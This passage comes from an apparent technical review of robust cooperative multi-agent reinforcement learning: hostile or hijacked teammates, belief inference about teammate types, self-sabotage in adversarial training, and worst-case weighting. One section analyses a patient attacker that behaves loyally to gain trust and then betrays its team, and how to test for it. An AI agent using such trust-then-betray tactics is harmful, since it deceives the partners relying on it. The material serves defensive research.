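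Lowering the limit makes the agents less cautious, but it also trains them to cope with small deviations by everyone, which prepares them poorly for a single teammate that has become fully hostile. Li, Guo and colleagues chose the largest limit that still left M3DDPG with its best clean performance. In StarCraft II, a hostile unit could then lead two of its three teammates away from the fight just by walking off, leaving the last one to face three enemies. They also had to adapt M3DDPG, which was designed for continuous actions, to games with discrete ones, so the original method might do better in games with continuous actions. Because they chose the limit to protect clean performance, their experiments can't show how much clean performance M3DDPG loses at higher limits.

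### Some agents hostile at random

Another option is to make only part of the team hostile and change which part from episode to episode. If $D$ is the randomly drawn group of hostile agents, the objective is approximately

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\min_{\hat{\pi}} J(\pi_{-D}, \hat{\pi}_{D})\right]$$

where $\hat{\pi}_D$ is the policies of the hostile agents and $\pi_{-D}$ those of the loyal ones. A teammate may now be loyal, so the agent earns something for cooperating.

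*Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed share of hostile agents. Each team member has a loyal policy and a hostile one, and the method randomly picks which it uses at the start of every episode. The hostile agents' reward is the loyal agents' reward with the sign reversed. Hostile agents can see who is on which side, but loyal agents can't, so they have to learn not to trust their teammates blindly. Different hostile groups reuse the same policies, which keeps the amount of training manageable. In a team of ten with five hostile members, a loyal agent could face 126 different groups of hostile teammates, but the method trains only 20 policies.

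The developer still has to guess the right share in advance. With too many hostile agents, the task may be too hard to learn, and a team that has always faced the same number may be inflexible when that number changes. Phan, Belzner and colleagues therefore draw a new share between 0 and 1 for each phase of training. The number of loyal agents then varies, which makes it harder to work out what each of them contributed. Their method, RADAR, estimates a value for each loyal agent and trains the sum to match the loyal side's return:

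$$\sum_{i \in D_{\text{pro}}} Q_i \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|D_{\text{pro}}|}{N}\, G\right]$$

$D_{\text{pro}}$ is the group of loyal agents, $N$ is the size of the team and $G$ is the loyal side's return. Episodes with few hostile agents tend to have larger returns, and the fraction keeps those episodes from dominating the training.

The published procedure rounds the number of hostile agents up, so any share above zero gives at least one. In a team of four, phases with one, two, three and four hostile agents would be equally common, and the team would almost never practise its ordinary task. Phan, Belzner and colleagues nevertheless report that RADAR is competitive with leading methods in cooperative settings and has better worst-case performance against a varying number of unfamiliar adversaries. Episodes with few hostile agents may teach enough cooperation, but adding some episodes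 with none would be a simple precaution.

The tests measure clean performance, coordination and protection separately. To test coordination, they replace half of the team with loyal agents from another training run, a form of cross-play. To test protection, they replace varying fractions of the team with hostile agents from another run. Using the same replacements for every method makes the comparison fair and keeps computation low. But the hostile agents did not train against the team under test, so the protection scores are probably somewhat too high.

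Random selection can still make agents too cautious if training includes far more hostility than the team will face in deployment. In the invented example, an agent trained with half of its partners hostile would average −5 by relying on them and 5 by guarding against them, so it would learn always to guard. If 90% of its partners in deployment were loyal, it would then average 5.8 instead of the 7 it would have earned by relying on them.

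In *Robust multi-agent Q-learning in cooperative games with adversaries*, Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021) designed a method for systems in which particular agents are known to be vulnerable. Unlike some others in this group, it doesn't simulate attacks during training. They report that its policies earned higher rewards than those of ordinary and worst-case Q-learning under every attack they considered.

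### A hidden type inferred during play

In the threat model of Li, Guo and colleagues, one unidentified agent may be hostile for a whole episode. They call an agent's loyalty or hostility its type, and its teammates can learn about it from the agent's actions. The question is whether training uses that evidence.

Under ex ante robustness ("before the event"), the agent weights the possible types by how common they are in general:

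$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\left[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s)\right]$$

Under ex interim robustness ("in the meantime"), it weights them by how likely they are given what it has seen so far:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\left[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ lists each agent's type, and $V_\theta(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ given those types. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the probability of $\theta$ at the start, and $p(\theta \mid H)$ is its probability given $H$, the agent's history of observations and actions. Li, Guo and colleagues class the random-antagonist methods as ex ante, and say that M3DDPG and ROMAX assume every type is hostile.

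The invented example shows what evidence can add. Suppose a loyal partner puts out the right ingredient 90% of the time and a hostile one only 30%. The agent begins with a 10% belief that its partner is hostile. If it sees a wrong ingredient, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.44$$

which is well above 1/7, so it should guard. After a right ingredient the belief falls to about 4%, and it should rely. An agent that sees one ingredient before choosing averages 8.32 points, compared with 7 without evidence and 9.4 with certainty.

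Planning in advance does not necessarily put an agent at a disadvantage, because it could plan to guard after any wrong ingredient. The weakness of ex ante robustness, as Li, Guo and colleagues define it, is that the agent keeps using the original 10% after seeing the evidence.

They prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy weakly dominates the ex ante one. Against the worst attacker, and whatever the true types are, its return from then on is at least as high. The proof has three steps:

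1. The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, so its belief converges to the true types.
2. The agent always chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return under its belief. Once the belief is correct, that is the best policy for the true types.
3. The ex ante policy is also a possible policy for those types, so it can't do better.

The result requires a finite number of possible types, each with a prior probability above zero. If the prior for two hostile teammates is zero, the posterior stays zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of the evidence by the prior. Li, Guo and colleagues assume at most one attacker, so their agents never train with two hostile teammates.

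The comparison also holds the types fixed. In the example, an agent that correctly identifies a hostile partner earns 4, while relying on that partner would earn −20. Always relying earns a higher average, 7, but that average comes mostly from loyal partners.

The theorem does not cover the time before the belief is accurate. In the StarCraft II experiments, the discount was 0.95 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted 0.6% as much as an immediate one. An advantage that appeared that late would barely affect the return measured from the start of the fight.

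Two types of teammate may also be too few. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly argue in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a partner with little skill. A clumsy cook, like an adversary, puts out wrong ingredients, but its partner might do best to keep cooperating and either check the ingredients or give the cook easier jobs.

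An agent in use can't apply Bayes' rule exactly, because it doesn't know its teammates' policies. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate the types. Their method, EIR-MAPPO (ex interim robust MAPPO), repeats these steps:

1. Draw the types for the episode. Half of the time everyone is loyal, and otherwise one randomly chosen agent is hostile.
2. Play the episode. An attacker's policy chooses the hostile agent's actions. Each loyal agent's belief network reads that agent's history and passes its estimate of the types to the agent's policy.
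3. Update the attacker after every round of play, but the team only after every fifth or tenth round. Train the belief network to predict the true types, which the experimenters know during training.

The slower updates give the attacker time to adapt to the current team. The usual way to do this is to give the attacker a higher learning rate, but that made training unstable in the matrix game.

### Clean and attacked results

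Li, Guo and colleagues compared EIR-MAPPO with ordinary MAPPO and MADDPG teams, M3DDPG, and RMAAC, a method designed for false observations. They also trained a team that was told everyone's true type, and EAR-MAPPO, an ex ante version of their method without the belief network. They trained each kind of team with five seeds, then froze it and trained a new attacker to take over each member in turn.

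The first two tasks were the matrix game and Level-Based Foraging, in which four agents must cooperate to collect food on a grid. In the third, four StarCraft II marines fought three. The experiments also included false observations, agents that acted at random, and attackers trained on other teams.

| Task | Highest return achievable with a hostile teammate | EIR-MAPPO's average lead over the baselines across all disturbances |
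|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 50 | 5.81% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 1.0 | 5.88% |
| StarCraft II | 20 | 25.45% |

In all three tasks, EIR-MAPPO's clean return was about the same as MAPPO's, and its return against the newly trained attackers was close to the highest achievable. It was also as robust as the team that knew the true types. The paper plots the individual returns but doesn't tabulate them, so small differences in clean performance are hard to judge.

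In the StarCraft II games, EAR-MAPPO units sometimes managed to kite (retreat out of range so that the enemy has to chase them), but they spread their fire over two enemies. In one game, the hostile unit advanced as if to help. Two wounded units retreated, apparently expecting it to cover them, and left a weaker teammate to die. EIR-MAPPO units concentrated their fire, and a healthy unit moved forward to shield two weak ones.

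These results are good evidence that a team can gain a lot of protection from a hostile teammate without losing much clean performance. They are weaker evidence that inferring types is the reason. According to the published settings, the policy networks had no memory, while the belief network was recurrent, so it carried information from one step to the next. EIR-MAPPO could therefore use information from earlier steps that EAR-MAPPO could not. Giving EAR-MAPPO a recurrent network of the same size, but no training on types, would separate the benefit of memory from that of inferring types.

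The clean scores may also fail to show small losses in performance. The four loyal marines face only three opponents, so even a slightly worse team might win nearly every fight. During training, the experimenters saved versions of the robust team whose robustness had improved without a fall in clean return, which favours good clean scores. A harder fight, with the same selection rule for every method, would be a stricter test.

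The attackers also had limits. Hostile marines couldn't shoot their teammates. In the foraging task, the experimenters switched off collisions so that a hostile agent couldn't block the others' way, although a hijacked warehouse robot could block an aisle.

EIR-MAPPO also resisted false observations, although it had never trained on them. Li, Guo and colleagues explain that a false observation causes harm by changing the affected agent's actions, so its teammates face much the same problem as they would with a hostile agent. RMAAC, which was trained on false observations, withstood them but failed against hostile actions.

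### An attacker that waits

An agent can only infer a teammate's type if loyal and hostile teammates behave differently. If an attacker copies a loyal agent exactly, a correct belief about its type stays at the prior no matter how long the agent watches. The attacker does no harm while it copies, but it can wait to attack until the others depend on it. The dominance theorem does not cover this case, because its proof assumes that evidence eventually reveals the type.

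The danger is greater if the agent learned about hostility from impatient attackers. Suppose the agent in the example still expects hostile partners to put out the right ingredient only 30% of the time. It now plays ten rounds with one partner, choosing each round before it sees what the partner does. A loyal partner makes no mistakes, and a hostile one puts out a wrong ingredient every time after it turns.

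| Partner's behaviour | Always rely | Always guard | Update the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal for all ten rounds | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Hostile from the first round | −200 | 40 | 16 |
| Loyal for five rounds, then hostile | −50 | 50 | −26 |

Against an openly hostile partner, the updating agent loses 20 points once and then guards. If a hostile partner instead cooperates for the first five rounds, the agent's belief that it is hostile falls from 10% to 0.05%. It then takes four betrayals to raise that belief above 1/7 (about 14%), the level at which the agent starts guarding, and by then the agent has lost 80 points.

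An agent recovers sooner if it allows for the possibility that its partner's type can change. If it assumes a 1% chance in each round that a loyal partner turns hostile, it starts guarding after two betrayals instead of four, and its total in the last row rises from −26 to 22. The same assumption would help when an attacker hijacks a loyal agent halfway through an episode, and against the Wolfpack attack, which moves from one agent to the teammates that respond to it, so that no agent's type stays fixed. But it would also make the agent suspect a loyal partner sooner after a few honest mistakes.

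EIR-MAPPO has been partially tested for this weakness. Its test attackers trained against the frozen team, including its belief network, so they could have learned to wait before betraying the team if that helped them. They didn't reduce the team's return far below what was achievable, but waiting may bring attackers little benefit in these tasks. In the matrix game, each round in which the attacker cooperates to gain trust gives the team a full point instead of the half point it would average by choosing at random. Each betrayal of a trusting agent leaves the team half a point below that average. Waiting therefore helps the attacker only if it can then betray its partner more times than it cooperated. An attacker that learns by trial and error may also stop waiting before it discovers the eventual reward.

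A hostile partner gains more by waiting when one decision matters far more than the rest. If relying on a hostile partner lost the agent 200 points in that round instead of 20, the agent should guard whenever it put the probability that its partner was hostile above about 2%. After five good rounds, the agent in the example would put this probability at 0.05% and rely on its partner. If it recognised that a patient traitor would have the same record, its estimate would stay near 10% and it would guard. For actions that could cause severe damage, the agent needs a separate check on its partner as well as a record of good behaviour.

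Developers can test for this by making the attacker follow the loyal policy for the first $k$ steps and training it to do as much damage as possible afterwards. Repeating the test with several values of $k$ shows whether longer pretence leads to greater losses after the switch. They should also run each attack with the team's belief reset to its starting value at step $k$. If the team does better with the reset, its accumulated trust was making the betrayal worse.

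## Why an adversarial teammate can destroy cooperation in training

In the StarCraft II experiments of Li, Guo and colleagues, half of the training episodes had no adversary, and in the other half three loyal units could still fight together. When there are only two agents and every episode has an adversary, training can fail completely. Lauffer and colleagues call the cause self-sabotage. The training objective rewards an agent for its partner's failure, so the agent acts against its own reward in the game.

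### A game that one player can ruin

Lauffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one action and receive the same reward. One player, called the victim, is the agent the developers want to make more robust.

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

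Two players who want to score should settle on A with C or on B with D. Plain adversarial training instead rewards the adversary for lowering the victim's reward, so the adversary plays E. The victim then gets −1 whether it plays A or B, so training favors neither action, and the victim learns nothing about how to play with a partner who chooses C or D.

The same method works in zero-sum games such as chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In these games, the adversary plays best by hurting the victim, and E has no equivalent because no move can make both players worse off.

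### Requiring the adversary to be rational

The remedy of Lauffer and colleagues is to let the adversary use only policies that would be sensible with some partner. A policy is a best response to a partner if no other policy earns more with that partner. Their formalism, rationality-preserving policy optimisation (RPO), adds this condition to the adversary's objective:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} U(\pi_{\text{victim}}, \pi_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_{\text{adv}} \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \ \text{for some partner } \pi'$$

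Here $U$ is the victim's expected return and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. The partner $\pi'$ can be an agent other than the victim, even a hypothetical one used only in the calculation.

In the matrix game, the condition rules out E because E earns −1 with every partner, while at least one of C and D earns 0.5 or more with any partner. If the victim plays A, the most harmful action left is D, which is the best response to a partner who plays B. The victim then scores 0 but would have scored 1 by playing B, so it has a reason to change. It does best by choosing A and B equally often, which earns 0.5 on average whether its partner plays C or D.

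As in the earlier matching game, choosing at random halves what the victim could earn with a loyal partner whose choice is fixed. If the game were repeated, the victim could see its partner's first choice and match it from then on, so it would lose little over many rounds.

The condition has no effect in a zero-sum game, because the policy that hurts the victim most is also a best response to the victim. The victim's policy can therefore serve as $\pi'$.

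### Steering what the adversary learns

Checking the condition directly would mean searching through every possible partner. Rational policy gradient (RPG), the training method that Lauffer and colleagues built on RPO, avoids the search by introducing a third agent, the manipulator. The adversary practises with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and tries only to earn a high reward there. The manipulator's objective is to make the victim fail, but it never plays with the victim. It can only influence which habits the adversary picks up. One round of training goes as follows:

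1. Copy the adversary.
2. Let the copy practise with the manipulator and take one or more learning steps that raise its own reward.
3. Pair the updated copy with the victim and record the victim's reward.
4. Calculate how a small change in the manipulator's behaviour in step 2 would have altered the victim's reward in step 3, and adjust the manipulator so that this reward falls.
5. Update the real adversary by letting it practise with the manipulator, and update the victim by letting it play with the adversary.

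Step 4 depends on a gradient, the direction in which a small change to a policy's parameters alters a result fastest. In the matrix game it can be worked out by hand. Suppose the victim always plays A. The adversary plays D with probability $d$ and otherwise C, and the manipulator plays B with probability $m$ and otherwise A. The adversary's reward with the manipulator is

$$(1-m)(1-d) + md$$

which changes with $d$ at the rate $2m - 1$. A learning step of size $\alpha$ therefore gives

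$$d' = d + \alpha(2m-1)$$

After the adversary updates, the victim's reward is $1 - d'$. Raising $m$ lowers that reward at the rate $2\alpha$, so the manipulator learns to play B more often. Once it plays B more than half the time, the adversary learns D to cooperate with it, and D also exposes the victim's habit. If the calculation ignored the adversary's learning step, the manipulator would have no gradient, because $m$ does not appear in $1 - d$.

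The manipulator could train the adversary in situations so unusual that it would play incompetently with any other agent. To prevent this, the adversary also trains to cooperate with the victim, but with a weight of only about 0.05 to 0.2. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses all its influence.

Learning can also cycle. When the victim plays A, the adversary moves to D, the victim moves to B, the adversary moves to C, and the victim returns to A. In the matrix game, taking several learning steps in step 2 helped the manipulator anticipate the victim's reply, and the victim settled on the even mixture.

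### Results against rational attackers

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in a modified version of STORM, a game in which two agents collect red and green coins on a grid. When the agents interact, the game draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both earn a point if the colours match. In the modified version, neither agent could see the other's position.

They compared plain adversarial training with PAIRED, which rewards the adversary for the victim's regret. Regret is how much more a specially trained partner earns with the adversary than the victim does. They trained victims with each method, both with and without the rationality condition, then froze them and tested them against three attackers: a saboteur that could use any policy, a rational attacker that minimized the victim's reward, and a rational attacker that maximized the victim's regret.

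| How the victim trained | Reward at end of training | Saboteur | Rational, lowest reward | Rational, greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with RPG | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Plain adversarial training destroyed cooperation, and its victims earned nothing even with rational attackers. PAIRED did badly because the adversary could create regret by cooperating with the specially trained partner but not with the victim. Adding the rationality condition to both methods produced victims that earned far more against the regret attack than a self-play agent did.

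The self-play agent earned 0.98 with a copy of itself, whereas the adversarially trained victim earned 0.65 with an adversary, so the drop does not measure a loss of clean performance. The victim later earned 0.88 with one of the rational attackers, so with its best partner it falls short of the self-play score by at most 0.10. Its score with an ordinary partner could be lower, and measuring it would require clean cross-play of the kind used to measure lost coordination.

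The regret attack is also the more informative of the two rational attacks. A perfect search for the lowest reward would do at least as much damage, because both attackers choose among rational policies. But the actual search left the self-play agent with a score of 0.96 when 0.16 was possible. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest-reward attack finds weaknesses inconsistently, so a high score against it is weak evidence of robustness. The results are reported without confidence intervals, so the lead of PAIRED with RPG over adversarial training with RPG may not be reliable.

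### Partners trained to be incompatible

Self-sabotage also affects methods that use an adversarial objective to produce a varied group of partners. Adversarial diversity trains a population in which each policy does well with itself and badly with the others. If there are $m$ policies, the objective is

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[U(\pi_i,\pi_i) - \frac{\lambda}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}U(\pi_i,\pi_j)\right]$$

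where the weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of failing with the others. The hope is that policies which fail together use different conventions, so that an agent trained with all of them learns to handle variety. But policies can also fail together because they wreck the task for any partner they don't recognise.

Lauffer and colleagues found this in Cramped Room, the smallest Overcooked kitchen. The cross-play scores are for policies from the same population.

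| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

When paired with the wrong partner, cooks trained by the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve soup. Adding the rationality condition stopped the blocking, and training with the same objective then produced no incompatibility at all. The other methods' low scores therefore came from sabotage, since this kitchen apparently offers few distinct ways of working.

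A rational partner can still expose a serious weakness. RPG found such a partner for a cook trained by self-play, which earned a reward of 240 with its own partner. The cook's policy relied on both cooks circling clockwise. With a partner that went anticlockwise, which is an equally good way to cook, the reward fell to 4.6. A saboteur at the plate dispenser would have lowered the reward just as far without revealing that flaw.

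CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), was itself an attempt to stop sabotage that relies on handshakes, signals by which agents recognise a familiar partner. For example, two cooks might each step left at the start and cooperate only if the other does the same. CoMeDi adds mixed-play, which starts cooperative practice from situations that are equally likely to have come from self-play or cross-play. An agent can't tell from such a situation which kind of game it is in, so it has less opportunity to sabotage only cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues describe *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) as relying on the same idea.

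Their objection is that sabotage doesn't always require recognising the partner. In another of their matrix games, both players again share the reward:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Adversarial diversity with two policies could choose A with C and B with E. These pairs each earn 1, mixed pairs earn 0, and the objective is 2. Replacing C with D lowers the first pair's reward to 0.9 and one mixed pair's reward to −1. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the value in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, the objective rises to 1.9 + 0.25 = 2.15, even though D is worse than C whatever the other player does. Each player acts once and sees nothing beforehand, so confusing a player about its partner can't raise the objective. The rationality condition excludes D because D is never a best response.

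CoMeDi also failed in a version of STORM where both agents lost 0.1 points for every step that either spent on a particular square. Its agents learned to use the square in cross-play and collected a large negative reward. Agents trained by adversarial diversity with RPG avoided the square. In ordinary STORM, two of these agents would start by collecting different colours, then correct the mismatch by picking up a matching coin for part of the reward.

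The populations trained with RPG also coped well with partners from other training runs. In Forced Coordination, where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, RPG agents did almost perfectly with any partner, while self-play agents could often work only with partners that passed onions in the way they expected. RPG agents also had higher average cross-play scores than self-play agents in the two kitchens with the most room for different strategies. But in the version of STORM where agents cannot see their partner, adversarial diversity with RPG scored only 0.25 against the regret attack, not much better than the 0.16 of self-play. Preventing sabotage lets agents learn from an adversary, but they become robust only if the adversary also finds the right weaknesses.

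### Keeping the teammate competent

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) limits the adversary differently. It trains a single agent to work with unfamiliar but competent teammates, a problem known as ad hoc teamwork. Training alternates between creating a teammate with which the agent does badly and training the agent with every teammate created so far. Keeping the old teammates prevents the agent from forgetting how to work with them.

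ROTATE rewards a new teammate for the learner's regret, measured against the best possible partner for that teammate. Regret alone would solve the first matrix game. Action E has no regret, because the best possible partner also gets −1, so an adversary facing a victim that plays A would choose D. But rewarding regret can still favor incompetent teammates. In one of the paper's examples, a teammate chooses X or Y. With X, the pair earns 5 whatever the learner does, so there is no regret. With Y, the pair earns 1 if the learner plays A and 0 if the learner plays B, so regret is positive if the learner ever plays B. The teammate then chooses Y, and the pair can earn at most 1.

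The remedy is to reward the teammate for competence too. If its objective also includes $\lambda$ times the best return that any partner could get with it, X scores $5\lambda$ and Y scores at most $1 + \lambda$, so X scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is above 1/4.

A teammate could still be competent at the start of a game and turn useless later. Wang and colleagues therefore measure competence from situations throughout the game, including those that arise only when the teammate plays with the learner. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best partner could earn with the teammate from situation $s$, and $V(s)$ the return the learner would earn. The teammate maximises

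$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[V^*(s)-V(s)\right] + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{XP}}\left[V^*(s)\right] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{SP}}\left[V^*(s)\right]$$

XP stands for situations from games with the learner, and SP for situations from games with the teammate's best partner. The first average gives both equal weight. If the teammate blocks the plate dispenser when it plays with the learner, even its best partner couldn't serve soup from those situations. This lowers $V^*$ there, so the teammate loses reward.

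The test used a game of up to five rounds in which either player could end the game at once with a payoff of −1. Teammates that maximised regret only from the start of the game were almost certain to end it in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, whereas ROTATE's teammates almost never did.

Requiring rationality excludes different policies from requiring competence. For example, a cook might work perfectly with a partner who taps the counter first, but block the dispenser when paired with anyone else. This cook is a best response to the partner who taps, so it satisfies the rationality condition as written, but ROTATE would penalise it for the blocking. In practice, RPG probably discourages such behaviour too, because the adversary spends some of its training cooperating with the victim.

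The opposite happens with the dominated action D, which RPO never permits but ROTATE can reward. If the learner plays B in the second matrix game, the regret is 1.9 when the teammate plays D and 1 when it plays C, while the best possible returns are 0.9 and 1. ROTATE's objective favours D unless $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ is greater than 18. Wang and colleagues prove a minimum average competence that rises with these weights, but this does not guarantee that the teammate always acts sensibly.

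Weights can also be too large. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, intermediate weights gave the best results with unfamiliar teammates, because the learner learned less from training with very cooperative teammates. But in Level-Based Foraging, larger weights were better.

### Drawing partners from a fixed model

GOAT, the method in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, restricts the adversary to partners that a separate model can imitate. This model first trains on 100,000 recorded games between cooperative agents. It learns to turn a list of numbers into a partner's behaviour, and different lists give different styles of play. It is then frozen, so the adversary can only choose the numbers.

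Freezing the model keeps the adversary from inventing new forms of sabotage, but some of the partners it can imitate are useless. An adversary that only minimised the learner's reward kept choosing from a small group of these. GOAT's adversary instead maximises regret, which is the score a partner earns with a copy of itself minus the score it earns with the learner. A partner that can't make soup even with its own copy produces no regret, so the adversary has no reason to choose it.

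This definition of regret can miss good partners that score poorly with copies of themselves. A cook that only plates soup could be a good partner for a cook that does everything else, but it would score nothing with its copy because neither would fetch onions. GOAT's objective doesn't reward selecting it, while ROTATE would pair it with a partner trained to suit it. The frozen model also can't supply conventions that are too unlike its recorded games. That restriction may be an advantage for a developer who has good recordings of the partners an agent will meet.

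### Performance with unfamiliar partners

Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with several other methods, using the same amount of simulated play for each. They paired each trained agent with 9 to 13 competent teammates it had not encountered in training, some trained by reinforcement learning and others hand-coded. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with partners from separate self-play runs, which makes it a useful non-adversarial reference. The minimax method follows ROTATE's procedure, except that the new teammates only minimise the learner's return.

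| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | Fictitious Co-Play | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 63.8 | 77.9 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 85.8 | 129.0 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 186.2 | 181.6 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 101.6 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 50.5 | 83.1 | 36.3 |

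(Scores are average returns over six training runs, except in Level-Based Foraging, where they are the percentage of food collected.)

The damage from minimax training depends heavily on whether an agent needs its partner. In Level-Based Foraging and Forced Coordination, an agent can achieve little alone, and minimax training was the worst method by far. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything it needs in its own half of the kitchen, minimax training was the best method. An agent that trains with saboteurs can still learn to work alone, which is enough in Asymmetric Advantages but nearly useless in tasks that agents have to share.

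The same pattern appears with each agent's least compatible teammate. On a scale where 1 is the best return achievable with that teammate, ROTATE scored 0.47 and minimax 0.16 in Forced Coordination. In Asymmetric Advantages, minimax scored higher, at 0.64 to ROTATE's 0.56.

ROTATE beat Fictitious Co-Play on all six tasks, so choosing partners adversarially can improve coordination when the adversary has to stay competent. Its lead over CoMeDi was large in some kitchens but uncertain in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. CoMeDi's good results don't contradict the sabotage that Lauffer and colleagues observed when they paired CoMeDi's partners with one another. Wang and colleagues tested a separate agent that had trained with such partners, and it could still learn from the cooperative play in the population even if some partners sometimes blocked the way.

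Forty participants recruited online each played six rounds of Overcooked, one with GOAT and one with each of five other agents, in random order. In a kitchen where cooks could choose between onion and tomato soup, GOAT scored 38% more than GAMMA, the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit, the two did not differ significantly, possibly because both were close to the highest achievable score. GAMMA uses the same kind of generative model but draws partners from it at random, so the comparison comes close to isolating the benefit of choosing partners adversarially. In earlier tests with a program that imitates human players, GOAT was significantly better in both kitchens, so the program overstated GOAT's advantage with real people in Counter Circuit.

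Nobody has compared RPG, ROTATE and GOAT on the same tasks, so they can't be ranked from these results. The results also measure performance with unfamiliar partners, and most don't show how much performance an agent loses with the partner it would have had in self-play.

### Cost, scale and real saboteurs

All three methods take more work than ordinary training. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, adversarial diversity took about twice as long as training without a second policy, and adding RPG roughly tripled that time. Gradients that pass through another agent's learning step are also noisy, so each update requires many games. ROTATE trains every new teammate and its best partner from scratch, and GOAT needs a population of agents and a generative model before its adversarial training begins.

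RPG also doesn't guarantee that the adversary ends up rational, because the adversary takes only small steps towards a best response to a manipulator that keeps changing, and it may never reach one. The experiments used two-player games, most of them on small grids, and versions of the card game Hanabi with three or four colours instead of five. Wang and colleagues did extend ROTATE to more than two agents and to agents that see only part of their surroundings, but only in variants of Level-Based Foraging.

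None of this protects a team from a partner whose goal is to make it fail. Every victim in the STORM experiments scored 0.0 against the saboteur, including those trained with RPG. No training could have helped in that game, because a victim cannot score if its partner collects no coins. In a larger team, the loyal members might still succeed without the saboteur, but agents trained only with rational partners have had no practice at this. If hijacking is part of the threat model, the team must also train with hostile members.

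## Setting the strength, variety and share of attacks

When a team trains with hostile members or under any other kind of attack, attacks that are too strong can make the agents overcautious or stop them learning at all. If the attacks are all alike, the agents learn to resist only that kind, and if attacks are too frequent, the agents may forget how to do the task when nobody attacks. Most of the evidence on how to set the strength, variety and share of attacks comes from single agents and two-player contests, so applying it to teams takes some inference.

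### Weighting the worst case

Besides the usual limit on attack strength, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, add a second control, a weight on the agent's worst-case return. Their method, WocaR, doesn't train an attacker. It trains a network to estimate the return the agent would get if an attacker falsified all its later observations as harmfully as the limit allows:

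$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that the attacker could trick the agent into choosing in state $s'$. In practice, the method uses a slightly larger set because it calculates bounds on the policy network's output instead of finding every possible action. The estimate therefore tends to be too pessimistic.

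The policy is trained to minimise three losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \kappa_{\text{wst}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wst}} + \kappa_{\text{reg}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The training loss has three terms. The first is the ordinary training loss. The second is lower when the policy chooses actions with a higher worst-case return. The third penalises the policy for changing its action when its observation changes slightly, and the penalty is larger in states where a bad action would do more harm.

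The weight $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ sets the balance between clean and attacked performance. In the earlier example, the narrow bridge is worth 10 points with accurate observations and 2 with false ones, while the wide bridge is worth 8 and 7. Ignoring the third loss, the agent compares $10 + 2\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ with $8 + 7\kappa_{\text{wst}}$, so it takes the wide bridge once the weight exceeds 0.4. A real task contains many such choices. As the weight rises, the agent first makes the changes that gain the most protection per point of clean return lost, then those that gain less.

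Liang and colleagues tried 40 weights between 0 and 1 when training agents on three simulated robots. Higher weights raised the return under attack and lowered the clean return. Like ordinary agents, those trained with a weight near zero had a high clean return and an extremely low return under attack.

For their main results, they used a weight of 0.8 on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and 0.5 on Ant and the Atari games. The table uses PA-AD, a learned attacker that they describe as the strongest available. Hardening improves the average score when the share of attacked episodes is above the value in the last column.

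| Task | Clean return, ordinary → WocaR | Attacked return, ordinary → WocaR | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → 6,032 | −356 → 4,269 | 19% |
| Hopper | 3,167 → 3,616 | 160 → 2,579 | 0% |
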